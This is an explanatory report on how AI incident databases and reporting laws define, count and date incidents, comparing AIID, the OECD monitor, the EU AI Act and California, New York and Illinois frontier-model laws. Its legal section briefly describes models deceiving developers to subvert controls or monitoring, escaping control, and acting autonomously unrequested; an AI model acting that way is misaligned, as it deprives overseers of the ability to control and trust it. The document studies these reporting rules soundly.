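# How Time Windows, Severity Cutoffs and Causation Rules Decide Which AI Incidents Are Counted

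## The parts of an AI incident definition

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is involved in harm. Some definitions also include near misses, in which an event could readily have caused harm but something outside the system prevented it. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, still called the term "emerging" when they wrote definitions for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Since then, researchers have built public databases of incidents, AI companies have published rules on which dangers would make them add safeguards, and legislatures have begun to require reports to government. Each group based its definition on the harms it cares about, so the same event can count under one definition and not under another.

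On the morning of January 23, 2026, for example, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two vehicles into the path of the taxi, which was travelling at 17 mph. The taxi braked but still hit her. She fell, walked to the curb, reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

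The AI Incident Database records this crash as *Incident 1361*. Waymo also had to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, under a standing order on crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) shows that Waymo notified the agency on the day of the crash and filed the required report on January 28, the day the agency opened an investigation. The OECD's definition of an AI incident also covers the crash, because it includes any injury to a person, but the crash is not severe enough for the OECD's second category, the "serious AI incident". It would also not meet the European Union's definition of a "serious incident", which includes injuries only if they seriously harm a person's health.

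### What the definitions are for

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects cases of harm so that researchers and developers can avoid repeating them. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically picks incidents out of the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the monitor's goal as tracking events in real time and giving policymakers evidence.

A company's safety framework is used to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, not to classify past events like the Santa Monica crash. The developer specifies in advance which capabilities, and how much potential harm, would trigger extra protections. The harm is usually a forecast, and nobody has to have been hurt for the protections to apply.

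Some laws make it mandatory to report incidents. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, requires this of providers of "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025) lists the aims of this duty as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. The Commission then expected the duty to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the high-risk obligations were delayed by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

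### The core wordings

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is "implicated". The word "alleged" means that the editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether every claim is true. Financial loss, psychological harm and damage to a reputation or an institution can also count as harm.

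The OECD's definition is longer and comes in tiers. For Perset and Aranda, an AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of four kinds:

- injury or other harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
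- harm to property, communities or the environment

A serious AI incident is defined the same way as an AI incident, but each harm is more severe, such as death or serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. It can be over quickly or last for years. Perset and Aranda add that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently, so the tiers provide a template more than a fixed scale of severity.

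AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), a public repository, defines an event more narrowly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public, amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and does or could do harm. The version in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) also begins with "sudden" but has no clause about harm. Read literally, "sudden" excludes any harm that builds up gradually, though the wording alone doesn't establish how strictly AIAAIC's editors apply it.

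Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it results, even indirectly, in a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD deliberately aligned its own definition of a serious incident with a draft of the Act, and the two look almost identical. However, the EU list leaves out harm to communities, the category in which the OECD places damage to democratic processes in countries that do not treat elections as critical infrastructure. The EU's clause on fundamental rights also omits the word "serious", so, as written, the definition covers a minor breach of someone's rights but not a minor injury.

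The Act's definition also uses the word "incident", which the Act never defines. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) found many of the definition's terms undefined or vague, and reported broad criticism from companies trying to build reporting procedures around them.

### Near misses and hazards

Atherton and McGregor count a near miss, which they call "near harm," only if something independent of the AI system prevented the injury. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot, the event is a near miss. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. Under this rule, the Santa Monica event would still have been an AIID incident if a crossing guard had pulled the girl out of the way, but probably not if the taxi had stopped short under its own brakes.

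The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda place near misses under hazards, which also include dangers that have not come close to hurting anyone, such as a flaw in a system's design. AIID's closest category is the "issue", which would include, for example, a paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack. AIAAIC's wording covers potential harm. Sidhu and colleagues observe that Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act excludes near misses.

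The OECD's use of "incident" for actual harm may confuse readers who know aviation, where the word refers to a close call. The AI Incident Database explains that in aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an "incident" is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but if it burns them, it is an accident.

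### Five parts

Take any of these definitions apart and the same five pieces come out, though several definitions leave some of them blank.

The event boundary is the rule for where one incident ends and another begins. The Santa Monica case is easy to count because it involved one car and one child at one moment. It would be harder if the same software made the same mistake outside fifty schools. Sidhu and colleagues list two related open problems: whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model that is spread across many people. The OECD's word "circumstance" sets the loosest boundary here, since a circumstance need not have a clear start.

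The severity cutoff is the least harm that counts. The definitions treat the Santa Monica crash differently because their cutoffs differ. AIID requires harm beyond "ordinary friction", the OECD's basic tier sets no minimum for an injury, and the EU requires serious harm to health.

"Time limit" can mean a reporting deadline, a latency window or an accumulation window. A reporting deadline is the time allowed between learning of an incident and reporting it. Under Article 73, this is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. A latency window is how long after the AI's involvement a harm may appear and still count. None of the four core wordings sets one. If a doctor had found a serious head injury in the girl six weeks later, Article 3(49) would not exclude it for being late. An accumulation window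 is the period over which separate harms are added together before a cutoff is applied. The core wordings don't set one either. Procedures can still impose time limits. The OECD monitor attaches news articles to an event for only four days, and its operators warn that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event.

The causation rule sets how closely the AI system must be tied to the harm. The EU and the OECD accept a direct or an indirect link. AIID's editors use a but-for test, asking whether this specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. This test can be hard to apply even to a simple collision. After one of its robotaxis struck a child, Waymo said the taxi had slowed to under 6 mph before impact, and that its model of a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at roughly 14 mph, according to The Star's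 *Waymo probed after robotaxi struck child near California school* (2026). The taxi caused the injury if the alternative is an empty street, but made it milder if the alternative is a human driver and Waymo's model is right. The model also takes the situation as given, whereas NHTSA set out to examine whether the taxi was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. The NTSB places the crash in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone.

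The last part is whether small harms are added together. The OECD goes furthest in allowing this. Perset and Aranda write that an accumulation of smaller incidents could lead to a serious one, and that they chose the phrase "series of events" partly to allow for it. But they don't say over what period to add incidents, which incidents belong together, or what total makes the result serious. The EU's core wording doesn't cover adding harms together.

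The table sets the four definitions side by side. The last two rows are not parts of the scheme, but they show its effects.

| | AIID incident | OECD incident | AIAAIC incident | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event boundary | Specific event or traceable episode | Event, circumstance or series of events | Sudden event that becomes public | "Incident or malfunctioning", with "incident" undefined |
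| Severity cutoff | More than ordinary friction | No minimum for injury; higher tiers for serious incidents and disasters | Disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Serious harm, except that any breach of fundamental-rights obligations counts |
| Time limit | No latency window | No latency window; serious harm may be prolonged | No latency window, but the event must be sudden | No latency window; reports due in 2, 10 or 15 days |
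| Causation rule | AI "implicated"; but-for test | Direct or indirect link | AI's role not specified in the core wording | Direct or indirect link |
| Small harms added together | A bounded campaign can be one incident; a study of a pattern without identifiable events is an issue | Yes, in principle; no method given | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Near misses | Count if something outside the system prevented harm | Count as hazards | Potential harm counts | Do not count |
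| Santa Monica crash | Counts | Counts, but not as serious | Probably counts | Does not count |

### Missing harms and flooding the recipient

A definition can leave out real harms, so that the people relying on the record never hear of them, or let in so much that nobody can find the cases that matter. Aviation faced this problem long before AI did. The National Academies' *Appendix D Data Requirements*, on aircraft safety data, calls for collecting the right kind of data without swamping the database with unnecessary material. Atherton and McGregor similarly advise their editors to set a threshold that admits more than severe injuries but not every software defect.

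How broad a definition should be depends on who has to handle the incidents it covers. The OECD monitor screens about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keeps somewhere between 10 and 30 of them, based on two figures its operators give. Language models do the sorting, so a broad definition adds little work. It adds more for a government office that has to investigate each report and for the company that has to write it.

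This is the main argument for narrow legal definitions, and *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) bases a proposal on it. Before releasing a system, a provider would write a "national security case" for it. If something later went wrong, staff would check the event against that document to decide whether they had to report it. To keep false positives from overwhelming the agency, the paper would limit reports to the gravest security threats, but it would include near misses, so an event could be reportable even if nobody was hurt. One weakness is that the provider's own document would determine what the provider must report, so a danger that nobody foresaw when writing it could go unreported. The paper also acknowledges that some events would remain hard to classify.

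A government can also avoid relying on a single definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and treats the policy goal as one of seven features a designer has to choose. The features it discusses include mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A government that uses both can keep the mandatory definition narrow and still receive reports of lesser events.

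The Santa Monica crash is a fair argument against setting the compulsory cutoff too high. One minor injury led NHTSA to investigate a driving system that it estimated was running in 3,067 vehicles. Under a cutoff of serious harm to health, Waymo would have had no duty to report until someone was badly hurt. But a low cutoff is practical for cars because collisions are easy to recognize and limited in number. To apply one to a general-purpose chatbot, a regulator would first have to define the equivalent of a minor collision.

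## How incident databases decide what is one event

A chatbot that gives the same bad advice to thousands of people is harder to count than a single car crash, and so is a hiring tool that rejects the same kind of applicant for years. To turn cases like these into separate records, AIID relies on human editors who follow a written guide, while the OECD's monitor uses software to cluster news stories and language models to sort them.

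### AIID's test for an incident

AIID keeps its evidence separate from its list of events. A "report" is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An "incident ID" is the editors' short account of the event behind one or more reports. Editors attach later articles, lawsuits and official investigations about the same event to the existing incident ID. NHTSA's investigation of the Santa Monica crash therefore adds evidence to the record of that crash but does not create a second incident.

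Before opening a new incident ID, an editor has to answer five questions, which Atherton and McGregor set out in the second version of their guide in October 2026:

1. Is there a specific event? A single occurrence or a traceable series will do, but a general risk, trend or criticism will not.
2. Is there an identifiable AI system? The exact model can be unknown.
3. Did the AI help produce the harm? If a company's AI program exposes employee data because of ordinary access controls, the answer is no.
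4. Was there harm or a credible near miss? The editor must be able to name who or what suffered, and the effect must go beyond routine inconvenience.
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source must support the essential facts.

Editors can depart from any of the guide's rules if following the rule strictly would make a record less accurate, less readable or less fair to the evidence. When a departure changes an incident's date or where it begins or ends, they are supposed to leave a short note explaining why.

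The fourth question sets AIID's severity cutoff, which is low. An unjustified account suspension, a court filing that someone later had to correct, or short-lived damage to a reputation can count. "Ordinary friction", such as a user's annoyance or a product's failure to answer, falls below the cutoff. The same error can fall on either side depending on what people do with it. If a chatbot invents a legal citation, that is normally a product error or an issue when a lawyer catches it in a private draft, but an incident when the lawyer files it with a court.

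An event doesn't meet the severity cutoff just because it affects many people. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to use "scale as a substitute for harm" and give the example of a chatbot outage. Thousands of complaints show that the outage was widespread, but it becomes an incident only if it has a serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care. This rule excludes many stories, since every popular service goes down from time to time. It also means that editors don't add small losses together, so if a million people each lose ten minutes, AIID doesn't record an incident. In job discrimination, by contrast, one unfair rejection is enough harm to count as an incident.

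### Issues and variants

When AIID launched publicly in November 2020, its only category was the incident. Over the next two years, its review queue filled up with reports that did not meet the criteria for an incident but still showed where AI could do harm, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022).

At least nine of those reports were about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors held these reports back because they knew of no case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian. They could instead have treated the system's mere existence as a violation of Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But the system might then fail AIID's but-for test, because someone could argue that the checkpoints' human operators would do the same harm without it.

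McGregor and colleagues proposed a second category, the "issue", for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". They borrowed the idea from computer security, where specialists catalog software flaws separately from the break-ins that exploit them, so that flaws can be fixed before a break-in happens. They also expected the category to be useful if countries began to penalize companies for hiding incidents. A company could disclose a problem first, perhaps in exchange for a waiver of penalties, and settle later whether it was an incident.

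The words "or be detected" broaden the category of issues to include harm that has already happened to people nobody has yet identified.

The same paper introduced the "variant" to deal with repeats. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. If every misidentification at the checkpoints became public and counted as a new incident, editors would have to investigate and classify each one and would soon be overwhelmed. Filing them as variants of a known incident takes much less work. Each variant's number follows the incident's number, so the fifth variant of incident 200 would be AIID:200.5. Variants also need less evidence, since nobody outside AIID needs to have reported them.

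The current guide keeps all three conditions. It also allows editors to record a repeat as a full incident if filing it as a variant would hide different actors or places, a different official response, or its historical significance. If nobody knows which system was involved in one of the two events, Atherton and McGregor recommend a looser "related incident" link instead.

### Campaigns, long episodes and statistical harms

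Some cases are hard to count even when the facts are well known. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents to find where the editing method had problems.

One of their examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, so the incident has no obvious start. It has no obvious end either, because many children went into foster care and families faced severe financial burdens. An editor could treat the whole scandal as one incident, as AIID does with Incident 101, or treat each family's case as a separate incident.

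Disinformation campaigns raise a similar problem. They contain many separate harmful acts, but journalists often write about them as one long operation and leave out the details an editor would need to separate the acts. AIID has one incident for Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine, and another for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, in a Russian disinformation campaign.

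Under the 2026 guide, a campaign can be one incident if it is a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Part of the campaign can also be a separate incident if it has, for example, its own date, victim or consequence that would be useful to someone searching the database. Editors link the two records as related incidents. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a record for every post or image, but anyone who adds up incident IDs may still count the same deepfake twice, once by itself and once as part of the campaign.

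Some harms emerge across thousands of people and may not be visible in any one person's case. Paeth and colleagues give the example of Incident 348, in which YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result of the election. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, but AIID indexed the incident, as it generally does for harms to society. Paeth and colleagues say such incidents are perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare.

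Atherton and McGregor both co-wrote that paper, but their 2026 guide is more restrictive. Harm to a "social system" still counts, but the editor has to find a bounded episode. For recurring claims about pricing, ranking, surveillance or discrimination, this means a particular deployment with traceable decisions or transactions. If a source offers only a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events, editors file it as an issue until they can identify the underlying incidents. Incident 348 involved one platform and one election, so an editor could still defend it as bounded, but a study that reports only a pattern would now normally be filed as an issue.

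This rule makes practical sense. It separates events that happened to people from studies of biased outputs, which measure what a system tends to do. Issues also stay in the database, so the information isn't lost. But discrimination by software is often visible only in statistics, because a rejected applicant usually can't compare their result with anyone else's. Under this rule, anyone who counts only incidents will therefore miss harms for which statistics are the best evidence.

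### Choosing the date

Each incident ID has one main date, even if the harm went on for years. Atherton and McGregor give editors an order of preference:

1. the date of the harmful event
2. for an ongoing episode, the date when harm first occurred
3. for a bounded series, the earliest identifiable event
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, if the date of the event itself can't be established
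5. the first public report of harm
6. the publication date of the main source, as a last resort

For a discrimination case, editors should use the date of the earliest documented discriminatory decision as the incident's start date. They should not replace it with the filing date of a class action, even if the lawsuit brought the case to light.

AIID's record of a lawsuit against Workday, a company that sells human-resources software, shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as one event. The record's only source, The Register's *Workday sued for discrimination over candidate screening* (2023), describes the complaint of Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. Since 2018, Mobley had applied for 80 to 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's tools, and got none of them. Workday replied that the lawsuit was without merit.

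The AI Incident Database dates *Incident 489* to June 3, 2019. The article mentions nothing that happened on that day, and the rejections it describes may go back to 2018. The same record has a second set of annotations, based on a classification scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which dates the incident to February 2023, more than three and a half years later. The annotations apparently use that date because Mobley sued then, although the scheme's instructions call for the date of the earliest harm or occurrence.

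### How the OECD monitor builds an event

The OECD monitor begins with news coverage and looks for harm afterwards. The OECD describes five steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same happening. The monitor retrieves the groups with tags such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition".
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each group and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
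3. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, this time using their content, and the group takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard. If no article describes either an incident or a hazard, the monitor drops the event.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets. The monitor ranks the articles by their outlet's standing in its own country.
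5. The software compares the new summary with those already in the monitor and picks out the ten most similar. To do this it converts each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists match. Then o3-mini decides whether any of the ten belong with the new event. If none do, the monitor creates a new record.

The monitor runs this process daily on events from the previous one to four days. The OECD chose its four-day limit on adding articles to cover the peak of media attention. But news about a single harm often comes in bursts, for example when someone sues, a judge rules or the parties settle, and each burst can become a separate event.

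In principle, the fifth step could prevent this. The OECD states no age limit for the records its software searches, so the software could match a story about a court ruling with a record from the year before, but that doesn't establish how often it does.

This process dates from November 2024. Before then, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, a smaller model classified sentences by whether they described an AI incident involving a particular pair of names, such as Tesla and Autopilot. Its developers trained it on 766 sentences that described an incident and 996 similar ones that did not. The OECD has been relabeling the older records with the newer method to make the two periods consistent.

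The OECD's description of its method from December 2026 has the same steps, four-day limit and three language models as its description from September 2025. If the later description is up to date, the monitor still sorts the news with models from 2024 and early 2025. The description may be incomplete, though, because some articles in the monitor have the label "Complementary Information", which is not one of the three categories in the published method.

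### One lawsuit, three records

The Workday case shows what the four-day limit does. AIID has one incident for it. The OECD monitor has at least three:

- The OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuits Over AI-Powered Discriminatory Hiring Practices* (2025) is dated May 23, 2025, and covers the claims of Mobley and four other plaintiffs.
- The OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Discrimination* (2025) is dated August 12, 2025, and covers the same class action along with the growing legal risk for Workday's customers.
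- The OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026) is dated June 22, 2026, and covers a judge's decision to let most of the claims go ahead.

Under AIID's rules, the second and third would be later reports on an existing incident. The three dates reflect when the news came out, and none is close to the rejections, which began years earlier, or even to the original lawsuit in 2023.

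The August record also shows how loose the clustering can be. Two of its four articles are about the lawsuit. The other two report surveys of how workers feel about AI agents and have nothing to do with Workday's screening tools. The models correctly labeled both surveys as complementary information, but the articles stayed in the record, leaving a two-to-two tie that the published rule about the most common label doesn't address. The record is dated August 12, the date of one of the surveys, but both articles about the lawsuit came out the next day.

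The monitor's models also tend to treat allegations as facts. The explanation in the June 2026 record cites the lawsuit and the judge's ruling as evidence that the harm is "realized and ongoing", although the ruling only allowed the case to continue. ITPro's headline gives Workday's response, *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. AIID's title for the case uses "allegedly", as its guide requires while a lawsuit is pending.

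The two databases differ even more in how they treat studies. The OECD's *AI Resume Screening Bias Favors White Male Candidates* (2024) records a University of Washington test of three language models on résumés. The models favored names associated with white people in 85% of cases, and women's names in only 11%. The OECD classifies this as an incident on the grounds that research has documented the harm, although its summary mentions no real applicant who missed out on a job. Its term "hazard" seems to fit better. In AIID, a result confined to testing is presumed not to be an incident, so this one would be classified as an "issue".

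Another record, the OECD's *AI Hiring Tools Lead to Discriminatory Outcomes in US Recruitment* (2026), is not based on a study or lawsuit. Its summary describes biased hiring tools across the United States but names no employer, vendor or applicant. AIID's editors would reject it on their first question, which is whether there is a specific event.

A third example is harder to classify. The OECD's *Study Finds Racial Bias in AI Hiring Algorithms* (2026) summarizes a large study led by Stanford University, which concentrated on tools from the vendor Pymetrics. According to the summary, more than 25% of Black applicants and nearly 15% of Asian applicants "faced adverse outcomes". These were real people applying for real jobs. Atherton and McGregor write that a policy concern becomes an incident when an identifiable person or cohort is subject to a consequential decision. The applicants might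 be such a cohort, but Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to file a disparity as an issue if it has no identifiable events behind it. An editor would probably have to find out whether particular employers and decisions can be traced from the study.

### A hiring tool that wrongly rejects 1,000 people

To compare the two systems, suppose that an employer starts using a screening tool in January 2024 and turns it off two years later. During that time the tool marks down older applicants and wrongly rejects 1,000 of them, the first on January 15, 2024. The rows of the table differ in how the public finds out. The harm is the same in every row except the last, where the rejections are spread over five employers.

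| What becomes public | AIID record | AIID date | OECD monitor record | OECD date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None | None | None |
| A study in March 2026 finds that such tools disfavor older applicants, but identifies no employer or decision | An issue, so no incident | None | Probably one incident | March 2026 |
| One applicant sues in March 2025 over a rejection on June 3, 2024 | One incident | June 3, 2024 | One incident | March 2025 |
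| In September 2025 the lawsuit expands to all 1,000 people, and court papers document the first rejection | The same incident, with a new report | Moves to January 15, 2024 | Probably a second incident | September 2025 |
| The employer settles in May 2026 | The same incident, with another new report | January 15, 2024 | Probably a third incident | May 2026 |
| Instead, five employers use the tool, and reporters uncover the rejections at each one separately | Five incidents, or one incident with four variants | First documented rejection at each employer | One to five incidents, or more, depending on the timing of the stories | Date of each story |

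The OECD column assumes that the monitor handles the case as it handled Workday's and the two hiring studies. The monitor could do better if its similarity check happened to match the later stories with the first record.

Neither database's count would change if the tool had rejected one person instead of 1,000. AIID adds an incident when someone documents a separate event, while the OECD adds one when the case returns to the news. A long legal fight over one rejection could therefore produce more OECD incidents than 1,000 rejections that the employer settled quickly.

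The AIID column also depends on which version of its rules an editor follows. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues wrote that each misidentification at a checkpoint would be its own variant. By the same reasoning, the hiring tool would produce one incident and 999 variants. The 2026 guide treats a traceable run of decisions from one deployment as a single ongoing incident, and the table follows that rule. But the guide still defines a variant almost exactly as the 2022 paper did, so an editor with a list of all 1,000 rejections could justify either count.

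### Repeats of one failure across many deployments

As the last row of the table shows, neither database has a complete rule for counting one model's harm across many separate deployments, a question Sidhu and colleagues raise.

Counting the failure once is best for engineers, since there is one fault to fix, and it takes the least work. But it hides how far the fault has spread, because a flaw at one employer counts the same as a flaw at 500. Counting each deployment would show the spread. It also fits the way responsibility is often divided, because each employer chose the tool and could have checked its results. Counting each victim comes closest to measuring the harm, but a database would need records that usually only the employer or the vendor has.

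Paeth and colleagues suggest that what counts as one event depends partly on the purpose of the reporting system. A selective database can record just one good example of a failure. One that must record every instance needs a quick way to group them, particularly for chatbots, because even a small rate of invented answers can affect thousands of people when a chatbot has millions of monthly users. AIID has separate records for several Tesla crashes, but a single record for a federal investigation of the company's Autopilot system that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. In such cases, public reports often lack the technical detail that editors would need to tell one crash from another.

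Another option is to keep the individual records but judge them together. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes grouping incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period, then assessing the severity of the whole group. This would stop a regulator from dismissing five small cases one at a time. It does not settle whether a database should report the group as one incident or five.

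Both this proposal and AIID's variants depend on someone knowing that the cases have the same cause. Outsiders often can't know this about hiring tools, since a rejected applicant may not know which software the employer used, let alone why it scored the application badly. Even the vendor's name may not be enough. According to The Register, the complaint against Workday alleges that customers can configure its selection tools in a discriminatory way. If five employers each set up the tool differently, there might be five separate faults or one fault in the underlying product. An editor would need to see each employer's settings to tell which, and these are rarely public.

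## Casualty and damage cutoffs in reporting laws

Databases can record only what becomes public. A reporting law addresses this limit by requiring companies to report the facts themselves, but the legislature must decide in advance how severe an event must be before the duty applies. California, New York and Illinois have settled on almost the same cutoff for the most advanced AI models, and an event in July 2026 tested it.

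### California's four categories

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who develops one has to report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI policy documents, has four categories:

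1. Someone accesses, changes or copies out a model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has them can run the model.)
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

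Two of the categories depend on "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on or use of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Harm from information already public in a similar form doesn't count, and neither does a fall in the value of a company's shares.

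Only the second category directly applies the law's cutoff of 50. For stolen weights and loss of control, a single bodily injury is enough, and it need not be serious. On paper that is a lower cutoff than the EU's, which requires serious harm to health. But these two categories are still narrow because they require an injury. If someone stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would have no duty under this law to tell California until someone got hurt, and by then it could be hard to connect the injury to the theft. If a model escaped control and destroyed a company's data without injuring anyone, that would not qualify under the loss-of-control category either.

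The second category has an odd gap. Suppose a frontier model gives terrorists expert help with a chemical weapon, and the attack kills 40 people and seriously injures nobody else. Nobody stole the weights, the model was under its user's control, and it did not deceive its developer, so only the second category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read that category as requiring the full 50-person or $1 billion harm, so the developer would not have to report the attack. A state lawyer could reply that the risk was of more than 50 deaths and that it materialized, though less severely than it might have. The wording doesn't rule this out, but a developer that wanted to avoid reporting would have the easier argument.

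Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is harmed, so nearly all early warnings have to come from reports in that category. It does not require an injury, but it has several conditions that are matters of judgment. A separate 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not cover any additional events, because it applies only to those that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

### How the numbers moved between drafts

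California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Its final text set the cutoff for "critical harm" at $500 million in damage or mass casualties, which it did not define with a number. Developers would have had to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of such harm, even if no such harm had occurred.

SB 53 came from the same senator, Scott Wiener, and began with a broader definition than the one that became law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill from July 2025, describes a draft that set the casualty figure at more than 100 people. The final figure of more than 50 should therefore bring more events in. But almost every other change went the other way. In the July draft:

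- unauthorized access to a model's weights was reportable even if nobody was hurt
- loss of control was reportable if it damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount
- deception of the developer was reportable without any proof of increased catastrophic risk
- a catastrophe could arise from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident
- helping a person carry out a cyberattack was one of the listed dangers, whereas the final law requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight

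In its second analysis of *SB 53*, from September 2025, the same committee says the narrowing was meant "to address opposition concerns". Under the changes it lists, some categories of critical safety incident now cover only events that "actually result in harm". The amendments also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The committee lists changes that narrowed the bill and does not mention the drop from 100 people to 50, which broadened it.

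New York went through a similar process. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer had to report critical harm itself, but also four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of it:

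- a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested
- the theft, escape or misuse of a model's weights
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto this version of the bill unless California's text replaced it entirely, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the resulting text, which uses California's four categories and its cutoffs.

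New York did keep one broader reporting trigger. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) points out, while New York also requires one when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This lowers the certainty required but leaves the severity cutoff unchanged. If a model's weights leak and the developer has good reason to think that someone was hurt as a result, New York requires a report before the developer has proof. Neither state requires a report if the developer reasonably believes that nobody was hurt.

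Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same four categories and cutoffs, adopts New York's "reasonable belief" standard, and restores the independent audits that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. New York's law takes effect on the same day, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so as of early December 2026, only California's law is in force.

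| Text | People killed or seriously hurt | Damage | What a developer must report when nobody is hurt and the damage is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties | At least $500 million | Events that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Four kinds of event, with demonstrable evidence of increased risk |
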